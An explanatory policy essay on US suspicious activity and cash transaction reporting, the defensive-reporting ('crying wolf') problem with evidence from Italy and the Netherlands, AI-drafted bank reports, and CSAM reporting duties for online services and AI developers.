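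The legal test for reporting is broad. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The bank does not have to identify a crime, because a transaction also counts as suspicious if it is out of character for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. Filing a report does not freeze the money or close the account. The bank keeps watching and files again if the activity continues.

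The bank may not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it, though it may discuss the transactions themselves. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 joint statement in which regulators reminded banks of these rules. A bank can, for example, ask where money came from or explain that it closed an account because of suspected fraud. The customer never sees the report and so cannot correct it, whereas copyright law lets an uploader contest a takedown by filing a counter-notice.

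The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that keeps all the filings in a database police can search without a warrant. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to its search tool. Their staff ran about 2.5 million searches that year, and federal agencies that connect the data to their own systems ran another 61 million.

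Every month, FBI software checks the database of suspicious activity reports against open cases and emails agents any matches to their cases. In each of the 94 federal judicial districts, a team from several agencies also meets regularly to read reports and look for new cases.

### Cash reports and the volume of filings

Most of the filings in the database are currency transaction reports, which a bank must file whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day, whether or not it suspects anything. A busy car wash could generate dozens a year unless the bank has taken the steps to exempt it. Splitting up deposits to avoid these reports is called structuring, and it is grounds for a suspicious activity report (SAR).

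The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. A limit at that level would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, FinCEN received about 28.7 million reports of all kinds. About 21.5 million were currency transaction reports and 4.8 million were suspicious activity reports (SARs). Most of the rest were declarations of foreign bank accounts. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, which also uses FinCEN data, gives a total of 4.1 million SARs for calendar year 2025. The three-month offset between the fiscal and calendar years is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two totals are probably based on different ways of counting filings.

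Banks and credit unions filed a little over half of the 4.1 million reports. They often gave general reasons. The most common, at about 9%, was suspicion about the source of funds, closely followed by transactions with no apparent economic or lawful purpose. Check fraud accounted for about 7.5% and financial exploitation of elderly people for just over 2%.

### What the system costs

GAO examined costs at 11 banks and credit unions that it chose to vary in size and other respects. Each one's direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 were between about $14,000 and $21 million. On average, 29% of this went to verifying customers' identities and 28% to reporting. Compliance took up about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest, but Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* notes that one large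 credit union in the sample spent 4.9%.

Critics of the system cite a far larger cost. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the annual cost to industry at $59 billion. That figure comes from a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. The study covered all financial crime compliance, while GAO counted only what 11 institutions spent directly on one set of rules.

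The difference in scope may not be the whole explanation. If compliance took up 2% of operating expenses everywhere, as it did at the smallest banks in GAO's sample, a cost of $59 billion would imply operating expenses of nearly $3 trillion, or about a tenth of the US economy. GAO's sample is too small to establish the total, but $59 billion looks like an upper estimate.

Federal agencies must also estimate the paperwork burden of the forms they require. These estimates cover the work of gathering, keeping and filing information, but not the business a bank gives up when it turns away customers who would cost too much to monitor.

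Most of the cost falls outside the public budget. FinCEN's budget is about $300 million a year. Even if the industry estimate is ten times too high, banks and other filers would still spend about 20 times that amount.

### How much the police use the reports

The most careful evidence on benefits is GAO's survey of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. GAO approached 5,257 people, and about 57% responded. It estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 used Bank Secrecy Act reports to do so, as did 44% of those who worked on prosecutions. However, prosecutors may not know that a case involved a suspicious activity report, because investigators keep the reports confidential.

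Use of the reports also varied by type of crime. Of the people who worked on fraud, 89% had used them, compared with 27% of those who worked on human trafficking. The SAR form had no separate category for trafficking until 2018, which made relevant reports hard to find.

At least 74% of users of the reports told GAO that they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one. The reports can also spare people from investigation. Among investigators who used them, 61% had at least occasionally found one that helped rule out or narrow an inquiry.

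These answers are good evidence that the reports save investigators work, but weaker evidence that they solve crimes. Anthony points out that people who get information for free will naturally say they value it. A former FinCEN director told Anthony's panel about asking the FBI how it used the data. The FBI replied that the data was a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address.

Access records show that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all suspicious activity reports (SARs) by December 2019. Agencies open currency transaction reports much less often. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of them from 2014 through 2023, and agencies accessed 5.4% through FinCEN's portal during that time. GAO found that in 2023, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports, even counting those they opened on their own systems. These figures probably understate use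 somewhat, because FBI software searches every report, including those that no agent opens.

Tax investigators have an argument for keeping the $10,000 limit. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in nearly half of the cases that the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a currency report under $20,000. A limit of $72,880 would have eliminated those reports, though it is unclear how many of them contributed anything to the case.

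GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of suspicious activity reports or the reports' effect on cases. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports helped. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive, government-wide data on the outcomes of illicit finance investigations. It recommended that the Justice Department work out a way to produce such data. A drug enforcement task force office took on the work, but the department closed that office in 2025, and the recommendation remains open.

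FinCEN's own satisfaction surveys add little evidence, because their response rates were between 2% and 10% from 2018 through 2022. In the 2025 survey, 91% of respondents who searched the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit how useful the results are.

### Two figures from the tax investigators

IRS Criminal Investigation publishes unusually detailed figures on its use of the reports. Supporters of the system can cite the fact that investigators consulted the database in 94% of cases in fiscal 2025. Critics can reply that the reports started only about 12% of cases.

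| IRS criminal cases, fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Investigators searched the database | 94% |
| Main suspect had a report of any kind | 88.6% |
| Main suspect had a SAR | nearly 80% |
| Main suspect had a currency transaction report | 66.8% |
| Case began with a report of any kind | 11.7% |
| Case began with a SAR | about 10.4% |

The 94% figure counts searches, including those that turned up nothing useful. The 11.7% figure counts cases that began with any kind of report. According to FinCEN, 89.3% of those began with a SAR, or about 10.4% of all cases. In most cases, investigators learned of the suspect another way, perhaps from an informant or another agency. They then looked the person up and usually found a report already on file.

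Anthony attributes the 11.7% to SARs alone. According to the article's headline, 28.7 million reports led to 275 investigations, a number based on an estimate of 2,631 IRS investigations that year. Applying 11.7% to that estimate gives about 308 investigations, but 275 is about right for SARs alone.

The larger problem is the comparison with all 28.7 million reports, because the IRS division is only one of hundreds of agencies that search the database, and three-quarters of the reports are routine cash reports. Anthony therefore tries a more generous calculation with the FBI, which arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal 2025. If the reports had prompted all of those arrests, that would be about one arrest for every 4,800 reports, or one for every 800 SARs.

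According to FinCEN's figures, people under investigation by five FBI programs, including those for complex financial crime and international terrorism, appeared in some 20,000 SARs during the year, about 0.4% of the total. This suggests that only a small share of SARs reaches any one group of investigators. It does not measure the share of SARs that are useful, because other agencies investigate most crimes and a report may become useful years later.

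### Deterrence and crimes that police would have found anyway

Neither of the IRS figures measures deterrence. Bank checks may keep some criminals away from banks or force them to pay a professional money launderer. Either would make crime less profitable without producing a case. If deterrence worked very well, reports might even lead to fewer investigations because there would be fewer launderers. But a criminal who switches to cash couriers also disappears from the bank's records, and the crime continues.

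The figures also don't show what would have happened without the reports. A SAR on someone the police already suspected may have saved them months of work or none. A case that began with a SAR might otherwise have begun a little later, with a complaint from a victim. The IRS division reports a 98% conviction rate for cases with a filing on the main suspect, but almost 89% of the cases it recommended for prosecution had such a filing, so there are few cases without one for comparison.

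Anthony argues that if most reports help only after the police have a suspect, the police should get the records with a warrant, and banks would not need to report millions of customers in advance. An investigator would have to know which bank to ask, but section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act already provides a way to find out. FinCEN sends banks the names of people whom agencies reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses.

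Such requests expose far fewer innocent people than millions of routine reports do, but they cannot reveal suspects nobody has noticed yet or patterns across banks. In September 2026, for instance, FinCEN published an analysis of investment scams run from overseas centers, based on 33,904 reports covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. Each bank would have seen only its own customers' part of this activity.

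If the system costs a tenth of what the industry estimates, it would have to prevent about $6 billion of harm a year to break even, before counting any losses to lawful customers. The scale of the scams makes that plausible, but the $12.7 billion figure measures suspicious transactions over more than two years, not losses that the reports prevented.

One small program, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, does measure money saved. It works with police and foreign counterparts to recover money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal 2025 it handled $362.6 million in reported thefts. Its partners froze about half of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims. Success is easy to count because the program starts with a known victim and a known payment, while a SAR often has neither.

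### Closed accounts and avoided customers

None of the banks GAO studied charged customers a separate fee for compliance, although one large credit union did (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). Banks instead restricted access to products and services they considered risky. When a bank drops or avoids a whole category of customers rather than judging them individually, the industry calls this de-risking.

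A bank can have reason to close an account without suspecting the customer of anything. In an invented example, a shop that sends money abroad for immigrants brings its bank $3,000 a year. Money transmitters may need closer checks than other businesses, and checking this one costs the bank $5,000 a year. The bank saves $2,000 a year by closing the account, even if it is certain that the shop is honest. If the shop's customers gain $20,000 a year from cheap transfers and have no good alternative, they lose ten times what the bank saves. The cost of checking is enough reason to close the account here, whereas the company in the earlier two-threshold example closed accounts because of a small chance of crime.

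De-risking is a well-founded concern, but data on account closures are too scarce to estimate its size reliably. GAO's 11 institutions were not a representative sample, and FinCEN's annual review counts arrests and seizures but not customers who lost their accounts. Asking customers is also difficult because SARs are secret, so customers may not know whether a bank dropped them because of a SAR or because they brought in too little money.

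Sometimes the government itself singles out a group or an area. Along parts of the southwest border, FinCEN requires money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. If someone there pays cash to send $1,500 to relatives, the business must file a report that would not be required in most of the country. In September 2026, FinCEN renewed the requirement until March 2027 but shrank the area it covers. Businesses in California and Arizona no longer have to file these reports, and in Texas and New Mexico the rule now applies only in certain zip codes, not across entire counties.

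A proposal from November 17, 2026 would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they check a company's owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The IRS issues the taxpayer numbers to people who must pay taxes but are not eligible for Social Security numbers, including many immigrants. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it.

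FinCEN says these changes protect banks from illicit finance. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, because a future administration or Congress may examine why they collected the information and whether any of it went to immigration enforcement. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027. The proposal is an example of how identity checks can be put to new uses once companies have built them, and identity checks on AI users would carry the same risk.

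### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader change to how regulators judge banks' compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in FinCEN's announcement that Washington had long asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork." The proposal would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. It replaced a 2024 proposal, which FinCEN withdrew.

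The central distinction in FinCEN's proposal is between setting up a compliance program and running it. A bank that failed to set up a proper program could still face enforcement. A bank with a proper program would generally face significant action only for "significant or systemic failures," according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also acknowledges in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. A bank's regulator would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against the bank.

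If regulators followed this approach, a bank would have less to fear from a single missed report and so less reason to file on weak suspicion. Some banks might also look less hard for real crime. Everyday supervision could change considerably, because regulators might less often pursue many of the violations that don't involve weaknesses in a bank's compliance program. In fiscal years 2015 through 2018, regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year for violations of the Act, and GAO found that few of the violations involved such weaknesses.

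Three other agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued a matching proposal on the same day, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July. The comment period on the April proposals closed on June 9, and all of them were still proposals in late October 2026.

In August 2026 FinCEN also permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, but banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts. The November proposal would make permanent an existing exception that spares banks from collecting this information again each time the same company opens another account.

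The Treasury may reduce the number of reports more directly. In September 2026, Bessent said it was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Regulators have already clarified that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, and banks do not have to document every decision not to file, according to PYMNTS.

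FinCEN estimated for GAO's 2020 report that doubling both reporting thresholds would have cut currency transaction reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports (SARs) by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose useful intelligence, while some industry groups supported the change. The evidence on use favors raising the threshold for currency reports first. Those reports make up three-quarters of all filings, and agencies open very few of them, whereas agencies have reviewed most SARs at least once.

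## Why penalties can make reports less useful

Banks can owe millions of dollars for failing to report money laundering but owe nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Many respond with defensive reporting, filing reports mainly to avoid a penalty for not filing. One false report was about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) analyzed how such reports affect the government's chances of finding real crime. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

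### The bank's decision to report

Takáts's model has one bank, one government and one payment, which is either laundering or honest. If the bank pays to monitor the payment, it receives a private signal of how suspicious the payment looks. The signal is more often right than wrong but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report. Filing takes staff time, which FinCEN estimated at between half an hour and three hours per report.

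The government learns only whether the bank reported. A short form can't convey everything the bank's staff know about a customer, and nobody can reconstruct years later what they thought at the time. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and each increase in effort costs more than the last. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

A bank that has monitored a payment does better by reporting it when

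q × d × F > c

Here q is the chance that the payment is laundering, given the bank's signal, and d is the chance that the government would uncover the laundering without a report. F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. The bank's rule for reporting has the same form as the earlier rule for cutting off a user, with the cost of filing in place of lost revenue. As F rises, the bank reports payments that are less and less likely to be laundering.

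The fine must also make monitoring worthwhile. If it is very low, the bank doesn't monitor, reports nothing and risks the occasional fine. A higher fine leads the bank to monitor and to report what looks suspicious, which gives the government new information. If the fine is higher still, the bank also reports payments it believes are honest. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

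### An example with 10,000 payments

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 10 of which are laundering. Monitoring them all costs $20,000, and each report costs another $100. The police would uncover 5% of unreported laundering in some other way, perhaps through an informant. The bank finds 50 payments highly suspicious, including 8 of the laundering payments. Another 950 look slightly odd, including the other 2. The agency that receives the reports has enough staff to check 50 payments.

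Each of the 50 highly suspicious payments has a 16% chance of being laundering. With a fine of $200,000, leaving one unreported costs the bank 16% × 5% × $200,000, or $1,600, on average. A report costs only $100, so the bank files one. Each of the 950 merely odd payments has only about a 0.2% chance of being laundering, so leaving one unreported costs about $21 on average, and the bank doesn't file. If the fine is $1 million, the $21 becomes $105, which is more than a report costs, so the bank reports all 1,000 payments.

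| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Average number of laundering cases found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below $62,500 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0.05 |
| $62,500 to $950,000 | Files 50 careful reports | 8 |
| Above $950,000 | Files 1,000 defensive reports | 0.5 |

The lower limit is the fine at which monitoring pays for itself. Monitoring and filing 50 reports costs the bank $25,000 and protects it from a 5% chance of a fine on each of 8 cases. The expected savings equal the cost when each fine is $62,500.

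The agency can check all 50 careful reports, so it finds 8 cases. The 1,000 defensive reports contain all 10 cases, but the agency can check only one report in 20, so it finds half a case on average and none about 60% of the time. That average is a sixteenth of what the agency found under the lower fine, though still better than it would get by picking from all 10,000 payments at random. The number of innocent customers in the agency's files also rises, from 42 to 990.

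All this assumes that the reports arrive unranked and look equally serious. If the agency could rank them as well as the bank did, it would start with the 50 most suspicious and find 8 cases again. Even a rough software filter that discarded 800 of the 1,000 reports and lost only one laundering case would raise the average number of cases found to 2.25.

A large number of reports does less damage when the police already have a suspect and search the database by name. Then 1,000 reports that cover all 10 launderers are more useful than 50 that cover 8. American tax investigators mostly use the reports this way. The harm in the model occurs in the smaller number of cases where an investigator has to notice the report itself.

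### Lower fines and a charge per report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fine until banks stop reporting payments they don't find suspicious. Regulators could also promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines. The model even implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and a bank that fails to report will already be more likely to be caught. Takáts therefore suggested that the higher fines under the Patriot Act of 2001 might have been a mistake.

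The other remedy is to charge banks for each report. Every extra report makes the others harder to find, but the bank that files it does not bear the consequences. A fee would give the bank a financial reason to consider them. To avoid burdening the industry, the government could return the money to banks, as long as each bank's refund did not depend on how many reports it filed.

A fee on each report becomes necessary when filing is very cheap. Suppose software cut the cost of a report in the example from $100 to $1. A bank that monitored would then report the 950 odd payments at any fine above $9,500, but it would not monitor unless the fine was at least $42,000, so no fine would produce only the 50 careful reports. A fee of $99 per report would bring the cost back to $100 and restore the original range of fines that work.

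A regulator would have trouble finding that range because it depends on how good the bank's signals are and how much unreported laundering the police uncover, and both differ between banks. Takáts offered the remedies as suggestions for debate because the evidence was scattered.

### The American figures

Takáts compared the model's predictions with American data from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Broader measures of fines had been rising since the 1990s. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Meanwhile, prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined.

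This is what the model predicts, but a few annual totals cannot establish the cause. The decline in prosecutions began before FinCEN imposed its first fine of this kind in 2002, and the attacks of September 2001 may have changed which cases prosecutors pursued. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same.

FinCEN's statements are better evidence that defensive reporting was happening. In 2005 it expressed concern that banks increasingly saw the way to avoid scrutiny as filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. It warned that law enforcement would suffer if this continued. The warning makes it credible that defensive reporting hinders law enforcement, but doesn't show how many launderers escaped because of it.

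### What inspections did in Italy

Italian data allow a better test because Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, scores each one from 0 to 5 for risk, combining an algorithm with an analyst's judgment. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used these scores to see what happened after the authorities inspected a bank. They studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected.

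The researchers mainly used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after. They then subtracted the change over the same period at banks without an inspection, giving more weight to banks that resembled the inspected ones. This removes the effect of anything that changed reporting at all banks, such as a new type of fraud.

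Inspected banks filed about 3.6 more reports per quarter, an increase of 18%. About 1.7 of the additional reports had high scores (3 or above) and 1.6 had low ones. The share of high-scoring reports rose by an estimated 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −2 to +9 points, so a large fall in quality is unlikely.

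Nearly all of the increase came from inspections that the authorities followed up with action, anything from a letter of reprimand to a fine. After inspections, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk but only 7% more that they rated low-risk. The agency's scores showed no such difference, so the banks may have been overconfident or trying to look diligent.

Gara and colleagues present the results as reassuring about crying wolf, and they are reassuring for supervision of this kind. But the study is a limited test of Takáts's model. The authorities did not choose banks at random, and a high score does not mean that anyone was convicted. The typical bank in the sample also filed only about two reports a quarter. In the model, pressure on a bank that reports too little adds information, and only excessive penalties do harm. The researchers could not separate the effect of fines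 from that of milder measures.

### False positives and deterrence

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favorable conclusion about Italy. They examined the years 2009 to 2012, after the country had stopped relying on standard criteria and started asking banks to judge the risk of each transaction. The change was meant to reduce useless reports. Using regressions on the agency's data, the researchers found that false positives had probably increased instead.

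They also concluded that banks missed fewer real cases, but they inferred this from their theoretical model, because nobody has a list of the laundering that banks failed to notice. They assumed that the agency was always right when it dismissed a report.

In their model, people decide whether to launder money partly by comparing their chance of being reported if they do with their chance if they don't. In the 10,000-payment example, careful reporting flags 80% of launderers and 0.4% of honest customers, a gap of about 80 percentage points. Defensive reporting flags all of the launderers and 9.9% of honest customers, which widens the gap to about 90 points. This deters laundering more, even though mistakes rise from 44 to 990. dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in Italy.

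The trade-off disappears if the agency can't keep up with the reports. In the example, deterrence improves only if each report is as likely to lead to punishment when there are 1,000 reports as when there are 50. If the agency can check only 50 of the 1,000, a launderer's chance of being caught through a report falls from 80% to 5%. More reports can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how well the agency sorts them.

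The two Italian studies are compatible because they measured different things. Gara and colleagues compared inspected banks with other banks after the change in approach, while dalla Pellegrina and colleagues looked at reporting across the country as the change took effect. A new rule could increase false positives everywhere even if inspectors later pushed some banks to report more real risks.

### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

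The Netherlands made a similar change in 2005. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reports, excluding those about money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The banks' administrative costs fell by about 20%, or €8 million.

Dutch banks filed only 5,900 of the 2007 reports, and the country's financial intelligence unit judged 48% of them suspicious enough to forward to prosecutors. It judged only 7% of the 14,106 reports from dealers in expensive goods, such as cars and diamonds, suspicious enough to forward. The unit could check reports against police, tax and social security records, so it could find the serious ones more easily than the agency in Takáts's model. Unger and van Waarden acknowledge that this also meant a considerable loss of privacy.

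They attribute much of the difference between the Netherlands and the United States to penalties. American regulators had fined individual banks between $24 million and $80 million for failing to report. The maximum Dutch fine was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250. The Dutch combination of low fines, fewer reports and more convictions is what we would expect if large fines cause defensive reporting.

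However, the comparison is only descriptive, and the Dutch figures have other possible explanations. The 2005 change also raised one of the thresholds at which banks had to report, from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports even if banks had not become more selective. Money laundering became a separate crime only in 2001, so convictions might have risen anyway as prosecutors learned to use the new law. The total number of reports, including those on money transfers, rose to 214,040 in 2007, largely because Western Union and MoneyGram had become subject to the reporting duty.

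The decline also did not last, at least for banks. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later wrote that the number of unusual transactions banks reported had "risen sharply," and that its own enforcement powers had grown over the years. This is consistent with banks reporting more under pressure, but it does not show whether the additional reports were useful.

### Supervision, feedback and legal culture

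How the authorities judge a missed report may explain some of the differences between countries. Takáts assumes that nobody can check afterward what the bank knew, so the bank pays the fine however reasonable its decision was. When Italian inspectors find an unreported suspicious transaction, they ask the bank why it didn't report it and seek a penalty only if the explanation is inadequate. A bank that keeps good records of its decisions therefore has a defense and less need to report everything. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to be more lenient about isolated failures would move American rules in this direction.

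Unger and van Waarden doubt that supervision is enough, because a supervisor may be as unsure as the banks about what counts as suspicious, and just as cautious. They put more weight on legal culture. The United States had 373 lawyers per 100,000 people in 2005 and the Netherlands had 84, and American regulators were quicker to punish. Unger and van Waarden think Americans may not accept low fines for banks that miss crimes. But legal culture changes slowly, so it can't fully explain why the number of reports from Dutch banks fell and then rose sharply.

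Feedback could help banks report more selectively even if the fines stayed the same. A bank that learned which of its reports were useful could stop filing the kinds that never were, but American banks seldom find out. The Dutch authorities developed their 2005 criteria with banks and other industries, which probably gave banks a clearer idea of what the government wanted. None of these studies tested feedback separately, so its effect is still a plausible guess.

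### Reports written by AI

Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could make filing cheaper and so lead banks to file too many reports. Large language models can now draft a report in seconds. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, has objected to how some banks use them, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports*. AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want large numbers of low-quality, computer-generated reports that contained a lot of data but had little intelligence value. She also warned that banks might be filing in bulk to avoid penalties. AUSTRAC reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private.

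AUSTRAC was already worried about low-value reports. In proposals sent to two ministers in August 2025, it listed a "reduction in defensive reporting" among the expected benefits of clearer guidance on what makes a good report (AUSTRAC, 2025). *Cost to small business* (AUSTRAC, 2026), a February briefing, describes an effort to reduce the number of reports that "contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes." Neither passage mentions AI. AUSTRAC has said it received more than 450,000 suspicious matter reports in a single year, but it has not said how many were defensive or written by AI.

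AUSTRAC complains that other businesses report too little. In a supervisory campaign, it found that 98% of wealth management businesses had not filed any reports in 2025, while three businesses had filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's total. It has also criticized low reporting by branches of foreign banks. Many of these businesses behave like a bank in the model whose expected fine is too low to make monitoring worthwhile. Lowering the fine for everyone might improve the large banks' reports, but it would give businesses that don't report even less reason to start.

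AI could also make reports more useful. If it helped banks better distinguish laundering from legitimate payments, a wider range of fines would produce careful reports. Cheaper monitoring would also help. In the earlier example, no fine produced careful reports once a report cost only $1. If the cost of monitoring also fell, from $20,000 to $2,000, any fine between $5,125 and $9,500 would produce the 50 careful reports again. The agency could use AI to rank the reports it receives, as Italy's agency already does with its scoring algorithm. The danger that AI will make reports less useful is greatest where banks use it mainly to write them and the agency still has to read them one by one.

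Requiring AI developers to report their users could create the same problem. A developer's software can screen conversations and fill in a form for each one it flags, so an additional report would cost almost nothing. If the developer faced a heavy fine for missed cases, it would have little reason to hold back weak reports unless it also had to pay for false ones.

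## Reporting child sexual abuse material

A US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, already requires AI developers, like other online services, to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they find. They send their reports to a central body that passes them to the police, as banks do. Banks must also look for activity to report, but AI developers do not have to look for CSAM.

### What section 2258A requires

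A company must report an apparent offense once it obtains "actual knowledge" of it, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established to collect such tips and share them with the police. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, which means using the internet to draw a child into sexual acts.

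The statute, as reproduced on Zachary Kaufman's website, does not require companies to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offenses. Companies can be fined only if they knowingly fail to report. For a service with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine is $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for a repeat, according to PolicyRisk. Before the REPORT Act, the maximums were $150,000 and $300,000.

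Unlike a bank in the crying-wolf model, a company that overlooks an abuse image faces no penalty under section 2258A, because it did not know about the image. The statute therefore puts less pressure on companies to report everything, but it gives them no reason to search.

The law also lets companies decide what to include in a report. Grassley (2026), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes NCMEC's statement that the law does not require reports to include any specific information. A company can comply by reporting an illegal file without identifying who uploaded it.

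### From detection to the police

A developer can check a photograph uploaded to a chatbot by calculating its hash, a short code derived from the file that works like a fingerprint, and comparing it with the hashes of known abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that the organization's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies can use. At the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had access to it. To detect images that nobody has catalogued, some developers use a classifier, a model trained to recognize abuse.

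The developer then completes NCMEC's report form, often automatically. A useful report includes the file, the time of the upload, the user's details and the IP address, which helps to locate the user's internet connection. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and refers the report to the police there. In the United States, the report may go to a regional task force on internet crimes against children. In 2025, 77% of the reports concerned users in other countries.

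NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year. It flagged more than 53,000 to the police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. It classed more than 4.5 million as "informational" because the company had supplied too little information or the image had already circulated widely.

### Why police struggled to rank the reports

Stanford researchers studied this pipeline by interviewing 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society and spending three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Their summary, Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), calls the system enormously valuable and credits it with rescuing children and leading to prosecutions. Its main criticism is that police could not tell which reports to investigate first. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who uploaded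 a single file, with nothing in them to show that one would lead nowhere and the other to a child the uploader was still abusing.

Many reports lacked basic details. Some companies would not spare engineers to connect their systems properly to NCMEC's form, and moderators who understood the form left without passing on what they knew. People also share illegal images out of outrage or as a misguided joke, and companies must report those too. If a company did not mark such an image as a likely meme, the police had to work through the report before they could close it. NCMEC was slow to link reports about the same offender, partly because technology companies paid better and hired away its staff.

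Two court rulings made the work harder. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. NCMEC then avoided telling companies what to look for, and hesitated even to write down good practice, in case a court decided that the companies were searching on the government's behalf. In 2021 another appeals court held that the police need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company had viewed it. Many companies report hash matches automatically, partly to spare their staff from seeing the images, so the police may need a warrant to look at those files. Companies were also required to keep the material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time an investigator asked for more.

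Congress fixed the last problem within weeks. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) notes that the REPORT Act raised the preservation period to one year. The act also eased some of the liability fears that had made cloud companies unwilling to serve NCMEC.

The wider reporting duty greatly increased the number of reports. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the higher number a more realistic picture of the crime. But many of the new reports were poor. Meta filed nearly 1.2 million reports of enticement and trafficking in 2025, and NCMEC told the Senate that the police could not pursue many of them. Meta (2026) replied that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reporting. The Washington Times (2026) reports that investigators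 closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because the reports contained too little information to open a case.

Pfefferkorn, who worked on the Stanford study, also listed what remained undone, including letting outside researchers find out how many reports the police investigate and how many lead to prosecutions. Without those numbers, the evidence that reporting protects children consists mostly of individual cases and the judgment of people who work in the system. That evidence deserves weight, but it doesn't show how much another million reports would achieve.

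### What AI developers report

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. Anthropic filed 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Fernández (2026), an executive at Elon Musk's xAI, wrote in a letter to the Senate that xAI filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by late April 2026.

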